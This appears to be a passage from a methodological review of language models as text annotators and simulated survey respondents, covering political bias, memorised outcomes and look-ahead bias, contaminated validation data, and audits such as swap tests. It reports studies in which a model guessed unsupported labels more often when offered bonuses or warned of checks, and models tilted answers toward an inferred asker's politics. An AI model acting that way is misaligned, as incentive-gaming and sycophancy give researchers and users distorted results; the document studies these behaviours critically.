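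Researchers can also intervene inside a trained model. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to look for a partisan pattern in the internal numbers of Llama 3.1 8B. One direction in those numbers separated the parties well enough to rank a Republican and a Democratic tweet correctly about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing this direction while the model was writing systematically shifted its text. The experiment shows that the model uses what it has learned about partisanship when it writes, but doesn't identify which documents it learned this from.

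Measuring a corpus's effect on a model requires changing the corpus while keeping everything else the same. Feng, Park, Liu and Tsvetkov did a version of this in 2023, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They trained existing models further on partisan text, then used them to detect hate speech and misinformation. According to Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the political bias carried over from the text to the detectors. This is causal evidence, but a final round of training on purely partisan text should affect a model more than a two-to-one imbalance scattered through a few per cent of a web corpus. The models were also small by today's standards. The experiment shows that slanted text can bias a model's labels, but not how much an ordinary corpus does so.

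### Does a model's stated opinion predict its labels?

A researcher can use a model with opinions to label news articles, as long as those opinions don't affect the labels. Human coders manage this to some extent. One reason to expect the same of models is that the clearer the evidence in an article is, the less a prior leaning affects the label.

Suppose, as a simplification, that training has doubled a model's odds of answering "EPU=1" for stories about tariffs. For an article whose text alone justifies odds of 20 to 1, the probability of that answer rises from 95% to 98%. For an article whose text justifies even odds, it rises from 50% to 67%. An inherited opinion should therefore bias the answers most on borderline articles, where human coders are least able to catch it.

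Before testing the link between political position and labels, Debevc and colleagues examined how well the position can be measured. They gave eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families the Political Compass Test, a 62-proposition questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. They varied the wording, language, answer format and other features across 300 configurations. Most models came out left-wing and libertarian on average, but their coordinates moved considerably with the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format. Having a model explain its reasoning before choosing an option also moved them. The smallest models appeared centrist, but this may mean very little because a model that answers at random also lands in the centre in this design.

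Debevc and colleagues then instructed the models to play political roles while labelling hate speech and the sentiment of texts about particular topics. In hate-speech detection, the roles mattered less than the size of the model and the group under attack. In sentiment labelling, models agreed best with the reference labels when they had no role or a centrist one. The researchers found no simple mapping from a position on the political compass to a bias in the labels. However, a role in a prompt differs from an opinion acquired in training, and a model could play a conservative convincingly without labelling texts as a conservative would.

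Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) found in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* that language models' sentiment labels favoured left-wing politicians and disfavoured far-right ones when only the name in a sentence changed. This bias matches the political leaning that models usually show on questionnaires.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) examines tweets about abortion, of which 67.5% opposed it according to human labels. The figure was far lower with three open-weight models, at 27.9% for Zephyr and 43.9% for both Mistral and Qwen. A researcher using any of them would have reported that opponents were a minority. The models moved the missing tweets mainly into the category "none", for no clear stance. This looks more like a general tendency to avoid assigning strong opinions, which post-training could easily encourage, than a liberal bias. Since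 opposition was also the majority view, the data can't fully separate the two explanations. Testing the models on tweets that mostly support abortion rights would help, because a liberal bias would not reduce the measured share of support, while a general tendency to avoid strong opinions would.

On this evidence, a model's score on a political questionnaire poorly predicts the size or even the direction of its errors in a particular labelling task. A researcher who wants to know whether opinions about tariffs affect the labels has to examine labels of articles about tariffs.

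### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers who simulate survey respondents with a language model use the opinions it inherited from its training text as their data. The idea goes back to Argyle and colleagues (2023), who gave GPT-3 short demographic backstories and had it answer as the person described. According to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), the model could reproduce the distribution of opinions in the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, and Argyle and colleagues called the method "silicon sampling". A skewed corpus doesn't necessarily make the method invalid, because if the model has learned how views differ between groups, the researcher can simulate each group in the right proportion.

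An early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023), compared models' answers with those in Pew Research Center surveys. According to the research notes *AI-generated survey data*, every human subgroup was more representative than any of the models, and training on human feedback made the match worse. For *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 the characteristics of real participants in the 2016 and 2020 election studies and asked it for ratings of warmth towards various social and political groups. The average ratings fell within one standard deviation of the real ones, according to the notes in *Synthetic respondents*. This is a lenient standard, because a standard deviation on such a 0-to-100 scale is often 20 points or more. Of the regression coefficients, which describe how the ratings vary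 with things like age and party, 48% differed significantly from those in the real data, and many had the opposite sign.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old, but some of the same problems persist. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, finds that simulated versions of real people estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, finds that the simulations also exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

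Both distortions can arise when a model gives the most likely answer too often. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. A model that gives each simulated person the most likely answer for their party will report 100% and 0%, which removes disagreement within the parties and widens the gap between them from 20 points to 100. Sampling answers according to the model's probabilities would avoid this if those probabilities were right. But post-training often concentrates probability on the favoured answer, much as lowering the temperature does. An effect equal to halving the temperature would give 69% and 31%, almost doubling the original gap.

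The best results come from giving models far more than basic demographic details. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model, which then answered the General Social Survey as each of them. The model matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants did when they retook the survey two weeks later. Toubia and colleagues (2025) used more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives the accuracy of the resulting simulations as 72% on questions held back from the model, or 88% relative to how well people reproduced their own answers. Gallup, which is developing simulated respondents with a company called Simile, reports that early estimates for the general population were close enough to justify further work, particularly on topics similar to those in the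 original interviews.

These are real successes, but the interviews probably explain much of them. Someone who has talked to a person for two hours can guess a good deal about their other views. The method doesn't help researchers who want to avoid recruiting people, because it starts with interviewing a thousand of them. Researchers who have already done the interviews, though, may get answers to extra questions with little extra work.

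A model can also have high average accuracy and still never produce some kinds of people. In a survey on welfare and immigration, a simulated sample might match the share of support on each question but contain nobody who wants both higher benefits and tighter borders. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measures how well a simulated sample covers the combinations of answers that real people give. No model reached the human level on either of two surveys. With the main settings, all of them did worse than a simple procedure that draws each answer separately, as though a person's views were unrelated. When the models' answers were adjusted to fit the overall percentages, they did better than that procedure, so the models had learned something about which opinions go together. They still did worse than a standard statistical model that reproduces the correlations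 between answers.

### What would validate a simulated sample

Many studies check that simulated respondents match people on some questions, then trust them on others. Hullman and colleagues, building on the framework of Ludwig and colleagues, explain why this is not enough for a study that aims to confirm a hypothesis. They set out two conditions for using simulated answers in place of human ones. The first is that the model hasn't trained on the material used to test it. Otherwise a good match may reflect familiarity with that material and be weak evidence that the model will match people on new questions. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models with people on new scenarios.

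The second condition is that the averages used in the estimate stay the same when simulated answers replace human ones. Even an accurate model can fail this condition, because its errors may differ between the groups being compared, as they did between the daily and the tabloid. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by roughly 30%, and the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

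Researchers can verify this condition only with human answers to the same questions, so simulated respondents can at best supplement a human sample. The benefit so far is modest. Broska and colleagues (2025) added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the result was at most as precise as a study with 11,275 people. A similar exercise with two large social surveys gained up to 14%.

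A less demanding use is to try out a study on simulated people and then run the promising version on real ones. Mistakes do less harm in this case, but they are common. Cui and colleagues (2025) used language models to repeat experiments from 156 published studies. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, so a researcher who picks hypotheses this way will pursue many effects that don't exist. For studies on sensitive subjects such as race and gender, the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42%.

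Accuracy also seems to depend on how often pollsters have already asked the question. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, they missed by as much as 12.8 points. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the model had learned the published results of familiar polls and had no comparable source for the other questions.

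## When does a model answer from memory instead of from the text?

A model that has learned the results of old polls can repeat them when a researcher asks it to simulate voters. Knowledge from training can also affect annotation. Suppose one of the 10,000 articles is a short item from July 2011 that reports only that Treasury officials met congressional leaders. The model may answer "EPU=1" because it learned from other texts that the two sides were fighting over the federal debt limit that month. Economic policy was very uncertain then, but the answer is wrong because the codebook's criterion is whether the article itself expresses that uncertainty.

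Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, call a label evidentially valid only if the text supports it. Whether the label is true of the world is a separate question, so there are four possible cases. In this table of invented headlines, the model has answered "EPU=1" every time:

| | Policy really was uncertain | Policy was not uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Text supports the label | "Firms freeze hiring as debt-limit vote nears" (valid and true) | "Tax cut in doubt", printed by mistake after the cut became law (valid but false) |
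| Text doesn't support the label | "Treasury officials meet congressional leaders", July 2011 (invalid but true) | The same headline in a calm month (invalid and false) |

The label in the lower left cell is a memory shortcut, because the model drew it from its training data rather than from the article. Checking the label against the historical record would only confirm it. Comparing it with human coders' labels may not expose the shortcut either, since coders who remember that summer could make the same inference, and a random sample will contain few articles like this one.

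### Contradictory texts and uninformative texts

Wang and Song used famous names to test whether models answer from memory. They chose 995 people whose English Wikipedia biographies are heavily viewed and wrote short descriptions of ordinary people with the same names. Some descriptions contradicted the facts about the celebrity, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others gave only irrelevant details, such as that the person had joined a choir. The models had to label the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender from the text alone, and to answer "cannot determine" if it gave too little information.

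Each description also appeared with up to four control names replacing the famous one. One shared the celebrity's first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was invented. Any difference between the labels for the famous name and the invented one should come from information about the celebrity from the model's training. In October 2026, Wang and Song sent 121,594 prompts to each of three commercial models, which recognised between 93% and 99% of the celebrities.

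When the text contradicted the model's memory, all three models followed the text. Not one label in the main test matched the celebrity instead. The models differed when the text gave no evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for famous names than for invented ones, the age bracket 14.9 points more often and the country 6.8 points more often. Given a text about Sheryl Crow's long walks and vegetable garden, it chose "entertainment" as the occupation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered "cannot determine" every time on these three questions. (All three models often guessed gender from the name, but they did this for invented names too.)

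GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 labels without evidence, and 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the celebrity. A researcher who checked these labels against an encyclopedia would have concluded that the model was almost always right.

The shortcuts also varied with how long a person had been in the public eye. For occupation, the gap was 30.7 points for people who had received attention all year and 7.3 points for those who had received it for a single month. This difference can bias comparisons between people. Suppose 10% of short items about a famous politician and 10% of those about an obscure one express policy uncertainty. If the model adds an unsupported "EPU=1" to 17% of the other items about the famous politician, the estimated shares will be 25% for the famous politician and 10% for the obscure one.

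Gemini's good record on facts didn't extend to ratings. When Wang and Song asked for a leadership score from 1 to 10 based on a note about someone's hobbies, a famous name raised Gemini's average from 1.08 to 1.36. Claude gave nearly everyone a 5. GPT-5.6 Luna's average rose by 0.22 with a famous name, but in the data set aside for confirmation, that increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

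Real articles are longer and usually contain some evidence, so the 17% does not estimate how often shortcuts occur in them. Wang and Song also counted only exact matches with the celebrity's recorded attributes, so they missed unsupported guesses that came close. The firmer result is that two of three current models avoided factual shortcuts entirely when given a clear instruction, so a researcher can test models for shortcuts before choosing one.

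### Incentives, reminders and masking

Wang and Song next tested prompts with one added sentence. GPT-5.6 Luna's occupation gap rose from 17.0 to 25.7 points after a warning that experts would check the labels and that inaccurate annotators would be removed. It rose to 29.3 points with the promise of a bonus for every answer other than "cannot determine", and to only 20.0 points with an instruction to work fast. The other two models' gaps stayed at or below 0.1 points.

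Unsurprisingly, a reward for definite answers produces more of them. The effect of the warning is more worrying, because a researcher might add one to improve the labels. Wang and Song's explanation is that the model treats accuracy as being right about the person, and its memory of celebrities is nearly always right. They recommend defining accuracy in the prompt as faithfulness to the text.

Two safeguards reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's gaps to zero. One was a reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. The other was masking, which replaced the name with "[PERSON]". The reminder also made the model too cautious about gender, even where a pronoun made it clear, and accuracy on those texts fell from 85.9% to 77.7%. Masking raised accuracy on the same texts to 100%, but it requires software that finds every name, and it doesn't work for studies about the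 people named. A researcher can also label a sample with and without masking and count how many labels change, which takes two requests per item.

### Look-ahead bias

Memory causes a different problem in backtests, where researchers use old texts to test a model's predictions. An economist might give a model headlines from 2015, ask whether each company's stock will rise, and compare the answers with what happened. If the training corpus includes later reports of the price changes, the model may be recalling them instead of predicting them. Ludwig and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarkar and Vafa in which Llama 2, asked to predict companies' risks from conference calls held in late 2019, mentioned Covid-19 in over a quarter of cases.

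Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, write the outcome as

$$Y_{t+1} = \mu(X_t) + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where μ(X_t) is the best forecast anyone could make from the information available at time t, and ε is the part that nobody could have predicted. A forecast $\hat\mu_t$ has look-ahead bias if it is correlated with that unpredictable part:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu_t, \varepsilon_{t+1}) \neq 0.$$

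In their model of how this happens,

$$\hat\mu_t = \mu(X_t) + \gamma L_t\,\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

L is how much the model has memorised about that company on that day, and γ is how much it relies on such memories when it forecasts. Both lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose two old headlines each report that a company has won a government loan, and that news of this kind raises a stock by 1% on average. The first stock then rose by 5% and the second fell by 3%, so ε was +4 and −4. A forecaster who uses only the headline predicts 1% both times. A model with γL = 0.5 forecasts 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3% for the first stock and 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1% for the second. It gets both directions right, and its squared error is 4 for each stock, compared with 16 for the forecaster. For tomorrow's headlines L is zero, so the model will also forecast 1%.

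In this example, half of the hidden information removed three quarters of the squared error. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive the same relation for forecasts of yes-or-no events and calculate that 30% of the information gives 51% of the full advantage. A model that remembers no outcome exactly can therefore still appear much better at forecasting than it is.

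Look-ahead bias can also affect labels that nobody intended as predictions. If a model marks articles from August 2008 as uncertain because its training data includes what happened to the banks in September, an index built from those labels will seem to have predicted the crisis.

### A test based on recall

Gao and colleagues measure L by asking the model whether a company's stock went up or down on a given day, without showing it any news. The prompt contains only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date, and the model can also answer "unknown". They add the probabilities of "up" and "down" to get the model's lookahead propensity, or LAP.

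In July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its stock rose by as much as 318% the next day. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 when asked about that day without being shown a headline.

The test then asks whether the model's forecasts work better where its recall is stronger, using the regression

$$Y_{t+1} = (b + d\,\text{LAP}_t)\,\hat\mu_t + c\,\text{LAP}_t + e_{t+1}.$$

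The interaction, $d$, is the extra weight a forecast should get when recall is strong. A positive $d$ indicates look-ahead bias.

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023, before the model's training cutoff. The model rated each headline good, neutral or bad for the stock. A one-step better rating was associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher where LAP was zero and 0.30 points higher where LAP was one (t = 3.64 for the difference). The researchers also had the model predict companies' investment spending two quarters ahead from 106,994 earnings-call transcripts. The association between prediction and outcome was again stronger at higher LAP, but the difference was only just significant (t = 2.01), and the model's output rarely included a claim to recall the outcome.

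The model had almost certainly memorised some stock movements. The directions it recalled predicted returns even without a headline, but only in the half of the sample with higher LAP. LAP fell almost to zero for 2024, after the training cutoff.

It is less certain that the model used those memories when it rated headlines. Days with dramatic price changes get more coverage, so the model is more likely to remember them. A correct reading of the news would also be followed by a larger return on those days, so $d$ could be positive even if the model did not use its memories. Gao and colleagues point out that the interaction was insignificant in 2024, but LAP hardly varied that year, so the regression had little power to detect one. The headline ratings still predicted returns in 2024, and more strongly than before, so at least part of the model's apparent skill was real.

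Comparing models with different training cutoffs gives better evidence. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Gao, Jiang and Yan, trained twelve small models on web text collected up to successive years from 2013 to 2024. Each model rated headlines from the year after its cutoff, and the 2024 model then rated all of them. The part of the 2024 model's ratings that differed from the earlier models' also predicted returns, by 0.26 percentage points per standard deviation (t = 10.65). The twelve models scored similarly on general language tests, which makes it less likely that the 2024 model was just a better reader.

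Other backtests appear to be free of look-ahead bias. Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, asked GPT-4o whether each of 174,820 undated economic announcements, such as inflation figures, would strengthen the currency. A trading strategy based on the answers was profitable, and four checks found no sign of the bias. For instance, GPT-4o could seldom guess the year of an announcement, and the strategy's returns were unrelated to those of a portfolio based on what the model remembered about exchange rates. Izadyar notes that another check, a comparison with GPT-3.5, covered only two years and could have missed a small effect. Still, an undated inflation figure gives a model much less to recognise than a headline about Kodak does.

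### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to test the model only on documents that appeared after its training. Ludwig and colleagues recommend open-weight models for this, because their published weights stay fixed. But the usable period is short, and this remedy doesn't help a historian who needs labels for documents from 1930. Confidential documents are an alternative if they have never been online.

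Zhang and Stadie show that keeping the old documents and comparing a model's performance before and after its cutoff can mislead. They scored five leading models only on questions that were settled after the models' cutoffs, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, a pattern usually taken for leakage. A model has more relevant background for events close to its cutoff, so its performance declines with time even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden jump exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that could not have seen the outcomes.

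Telling a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't work well. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills in Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to disregard anything after the bill's introduction, it still completed 330. For 10,000 financial headlines, the number rose from 60 without such an instruction to 73 with it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes such failures to models' inability to date their knowledge reliably. Wang and Song's reminder may have succeeded because it only told the model to treat a named person as a stranger, which doesn't require dating anything. The models in the two studies were also two years apart, so newer ones may handle dates better.

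Researchers can instead train models, such as DatedGPT, only on text from before a given date. These models are much smaller than commercial ones. Some of the largest, described in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), have 4 billion parameters and come close to Gemma 3 4B and the first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA in common-sense reasoning and comprehension. That may be enough to rate headlines, but applying a detailed codebook requires a more capable model. Dating the text is also difficult. Luo and colleagues found library stamps, catalogue numbers and other modern additions in scans of old books, and say that filters cannot be relied on to remove them all.

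Masking names and dates makes it harder for a model to recognise an event, but it also removes evidence. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models predicted downgrades of companies' credit ratings significantly better from the original texts than from masked ones. Look-ahead bias did not explain the difference. Masking had removed numbers and names that helped the models interpret the rest of the text. The problem is worse for policy uncertainty, because the codebook requires a link to a government, and an article without "Congress" or "the Federal Reserve" may no longer show that link. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes replacing such details with similar ones from other texts. This keeps the article readable, though the model can have associations with the new name too.

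Some newer methods try to suppress memories while the model is answering. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, train two small models, one on material to forget (p) and one on material to keep (q). They then adjust the large model's score for each possible next token:

$$\hat z = z_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(z_q - z_p).$$

A token's score falls if the "forget" model favours it much more than the "keep" model does. The method greatly reduced Gemma 3's recall of company mergers, but it can be unstable when the small models expect a different answer format from the large one. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, use a prompt that provokes recall and then reduce its influence on the answer. This cut average backtested returns by up to 67% among the five models they tested. Returns for 2025 changed little for the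 three larger models, as they should if the method mainly removes memories. However, the test covered only five large companies.

### When the validation data are in the corpus

A model can also memorise the labels that a researcher uses to check it. If somebody has posted the articles online with their human labels, a later model may have trained on both. Suppose a researcher checks a model on 500 articles, and the model has memorised the labels of 150. If it labels unfamiliar articles correctly 80% of the time, it will score 100% on the 150 and 80% on the other 350, or 86% overall. The researcher will expect the model to mislabel 14% of new articles, but it will mislabel 20%.

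Models often memorise test data. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 reproduced two entire datasets often used to teach statistics. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), six models answered questions from a public knowledge test and then versions that referred to the same content indirectly. Accuracy in law and ethics fell by an average of 20 percentage points on the indirect versions, although these may also be harder.

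However, memorisation inflates accuracy more in some cases than in others. *DCR* (2025) estimates that Qwen2.5-7B had substantial exposure to material related to LIAR2, a collection of political statements rated for truthfulness. The model still classified only 24% of the statements correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing among the six categories. Lower scores on new data also don't prove memorisation. The language models in *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) did worse on eight datasets published after their training than on 24 older ones. A specialised model for tables, which learned each task from 16 labelled examples, also did worse on the new datasets, so they were probably just harder.

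Asking a model to recite a dataset, a simple test related to membership inference, can't rule out that the model saw the dataset in training. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) found that models could reproduce almost nothing of two famous datasets, even though the paper's other tests indicated contamination.

Testing a model on labels it could not have seen rules out recall of those labels. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested models that infer voters' ethnicity from their names. Its data included voter lists from Alabama, which charges about $37,000 for its list, and South Carolina, which restricts access. Neither list had ever been posted online. The models beat the standard statistical method both there and in states with more accessible lists, and they remained accurate for people who had registered after the models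 were trained. This is good evidence that the models were not just recalling the lists.

The researcher with 10,000 old news articles can't make them unfamiliar to the model, but can have them newly labeled. If trained readers label a random 500, the model is as likely to have memorized the events in those 500 as in the other 9,500, so its accuracy on the sample still indicates its accuracy on the rest. Fang and colleagues advise against sharing the data and labels before the test is complete. Other researchers will want the labels afterwards to check the result, but once the labels are online, a later model may be trained on them.

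## How can bias be found without seeing the training data?

Most developers keep their training data secret, so a researcher can't check whether it includes the validation labels, or whether it contains more attacks on tariffs than defences of them. Outsiders can still audit the model's behaviour. They can test its labels for bias, whatever the cause, or try to infer from its output which texts it was trained on.

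### Swap tests

In a swap test, the auditor changes one feature of a text and checks whether the label changes too. The famous-names audit worked this way, and the same design suits parties, countries, genders and dialects. To find out whether the party in power affects the policy-uncertainty labels, the researcher would proceed like this:

1. Draw 500 articles at random from those that name a governing party, and remove other clues to the party, such as ministers' names.
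2. Write one version of each article for each party, plus one that mentions only "the government".
3. Have the model label every version in a separate request, with the prompt and settings of the main study.
4. Count the articles whose label changes between two versions, separately for each direction.
5. Label one version twice, to see how many labels change without any swap.

Suppose 50 articles get "EPU=1" only when the left-wing party governs and 20 only when the right-wing party does. Swapping the parties then changes the estimated share of "EPU=1" articles by 6 percentage points. If the party made no difference, the 70 changed labels would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

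The test needs no human labels because it only checks whether two versions of a text get the same label. It assumes that the swap changes nothing relevant to the codebook, which is harder to defend when the swap involves party names.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Four models from OpenAI and Meta judged whether each statement was positive, neutral or negative about immigration. The models saw versions without a party name, typically beginning "We stand for", and versions with one, as in "We Greens stand for". Naming the Greens raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and naming the centre-left Social Democrats raised it by 6.7. Naming the far-right Freedom Party lowered it by 15.9. The centre-right People's Party had a small negative effect, which was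 significant only in analyses that allowed for differences between statements.

Ten human coders had done the same task for a 2018 study by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer. Their answers shifted with the Green and Freedom Party labels but not with those of the two centrist parties. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that the models are more biased than people. In their closest comparison, the Green label raised the probability of "positive" by 46 points for the models and 22 for the coders. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the statistical model measures effects relative to the unexplained variation in the answers, and a language model's answers at temperature zero vary less than those of ten people. The models' reaction to the Social Democrats is better evidence that they are more biased, since the estimate for the human coders was zero.

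Whether these shifts are errors depends on the codebook. If coders are meant to label only what the sentence says, the party's name should make no difference. The name is evidence if they are meant to label what the party intends, since a reader who learns that the Freedom Party wants a "modern and objective" immigration policy may reasonably expect restrictions.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested for bias by changing who a statement was attributed to. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on contested topics, under ten descriptions of the author. All four agreed less when the author was "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings fell the most, by about 6 points overall and 24 on international politics, compared with its ratings when no author was named. It rated its agreement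 with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The reason it gave was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. That is a poor reason to reject an argument, but it is different from a general bias against Chinese authors, and counting changed ratings can't distinguish the two. The effect also depended on the topic. The same attribution lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 23 points on the war in Ukraine and raised it by 1 point on the war in Gaza, so an auditor who tested only statements about Gaza would have missed the effect.

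A test can also swap the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ strongly. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the figure fell to between 14% and 43%. When the asker was a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85% and 93%. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already assume a left-leaning asker. When they had the models describe who was asking, 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, and in a separate test the models picked the Democrats' answer as the one the asker wanted 75% of the time. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence,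 and the rise for the Democratic asker may be small because the scores were already near the top of the scale. But the drop for the Republican asker is large enough to show that a questionnaire score depends on who appears to be asking as well as on the model. A swap test on articles is less exposed to this problem because both versions come with the same prompt, as long as that prompt is the one used in the actual study and doesn't announce an audit.

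### Comparing errors across groups

Swaps work poorly for some groups. Rewriting a post in another dialect changes dozens of words at once, and changing the name on a trade association's submission doesn't make it read like a government agency's. Researchers can instead measure the model's errors against human labels separately for each group.

The property to check is called measurement invariance. *Position* (2025) explains it as the requirement that a test measure the same thing in every group, and treats it as a precondition for comparing groups. For labels, it means

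$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{truth}, \text{group}) = P(\text{label} \mid \text{truth}).$$

In other words, the model should flag an offensive post with the same probability whoever wrote it, and likewise for an inoffensive post. Overall accuracy can hide a violation, as in this invented example of 1,000 posts in standard English and 1,000 in a dialect:

| | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
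| Offensive posts | 200 | 200 |
| Offensive posts the model misses | 60 | 20 |
| Inoffensive posts the model flags | 40 of 800 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Posts flagged in total | 180 (18%) | 260 (26%) |

The model is equally accurate for both groups, but it flags harmless dialect posts twice as often as other harmless posts. A study using these labels would report that dialect speakers write offensive posts more often, although the true share of offensive posts is 20% in both groups.

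Equal error rates don't guarantee a correct comparison either. A model that misclassifies 10% of each kind of post measures a true share of 20% as 26%, as in the earlier example, and a true share of 40% as 42%. The measured gap between two groups with these shares is 16 points instead of 20.

Checking error rates by group takes more labelled items than checking overall accuracy. With 250 labelled posts per dialect, about 200 in each group would be inoffensive, and the difference between false alarm rates of 5% and 10% would fall just short of conventional statistical significance. The check also depends on the human labels being correct. If the coders find the dialect itself offensive, a model that shares their prejudice will look fair. A swap test can detect this bias because it doesn't use their labels.

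*Position* points out that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina lean towards a version of the second explanation for the AI consultation described earlier, and attribute the gaps between texts and survey answers to how organisations present themselves in public. They also found that the gaps tended to be similar in neighbouring countries, which purely random scoring errors would not produce.

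### An audit for social-desirability bias

Survey respondents tend to give respectable answers, a tendency called social-desirability bias. Varun Kotte's *Two Wrongs, No Right* (June 2026) looks for a similar bias in language models that label text. Kotte had three open-weight 7-billion-parameter models label tweets for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony, using four prompts for each task, and compared their labels with human ones.

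The models erred in different directions. On offensive language, Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. On hate speech, Mistral missed only 5% of the hateful tweets but flagged 60% of the harmless ones, while Qwen missed 7% and flagged 53%. On abortion, all three labelled too many tweets as having no clear stance.

Zephyr correctly estimated that 43.0% of the tweets were hate speech, but only because its errors happened to cancel. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the others. A researcher who chose the model by checking only the overall share would not have seen these errors. With the same error rates, Zephyr would report 28% in a forum where 10% of posts are hateful.

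The alternative prompts didn't solve the problem. Telling the model that it was committed to safety and fairness lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 37.1%, when the true figure was 67.5%. Describing the model as a deterministic classification function lowered Mistral's estimate to 38.2%. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer raised it to 53.9% but lowered Qwen's from 43.9% to 40.7%.

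These error rates are clear, but social desirability is only one possible cause. Kotte counts both reluctance and eagerness to flag as signs of it, which makes the explanation hard to refute. The prompts didn't define hate speech, so Mistral may have applied a broader definition than the human coders did. Larger models may behave differently, but the method works for any model and needs only the two error rates for each label.

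### Testing consistency before agreement

A changed label in a swap test means little if a typing error in the prompt would have changed it too. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, therefore test a model's consistency before they compare it with people. Item response theory is the family of statistical models that includes the many-facet Rasch model. Here the prompts take the place of the raters. The probability that text j gets a rating of at least k with prompt p is

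$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})]}.$$

θ is the quality of the text, β is the quality at which a rating of k or higher becomes an even bet, and α is how sharply the rating responds to quality.

In the first phase, the model rates every text with the original prompt and with three trivial variants, which contain typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. Choi and colleagues then calculate two numbers. One measures how much the spread of quality within each rating varies between the prompts, and it should stay below 10% of the average spread. The other is the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error, and it should exceed 0.7. Only a model that meets both thresholds should go on to the second phase, which compares its quality estimates with those from human ratings.

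None of the seven models passed on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries but not coherence. No model met the first threshold on any of six criteria for judging images. More detailed instructions generally made the ratings less sensitive to the prompt, and switching from a three-point to a five-point scale improved the second number.

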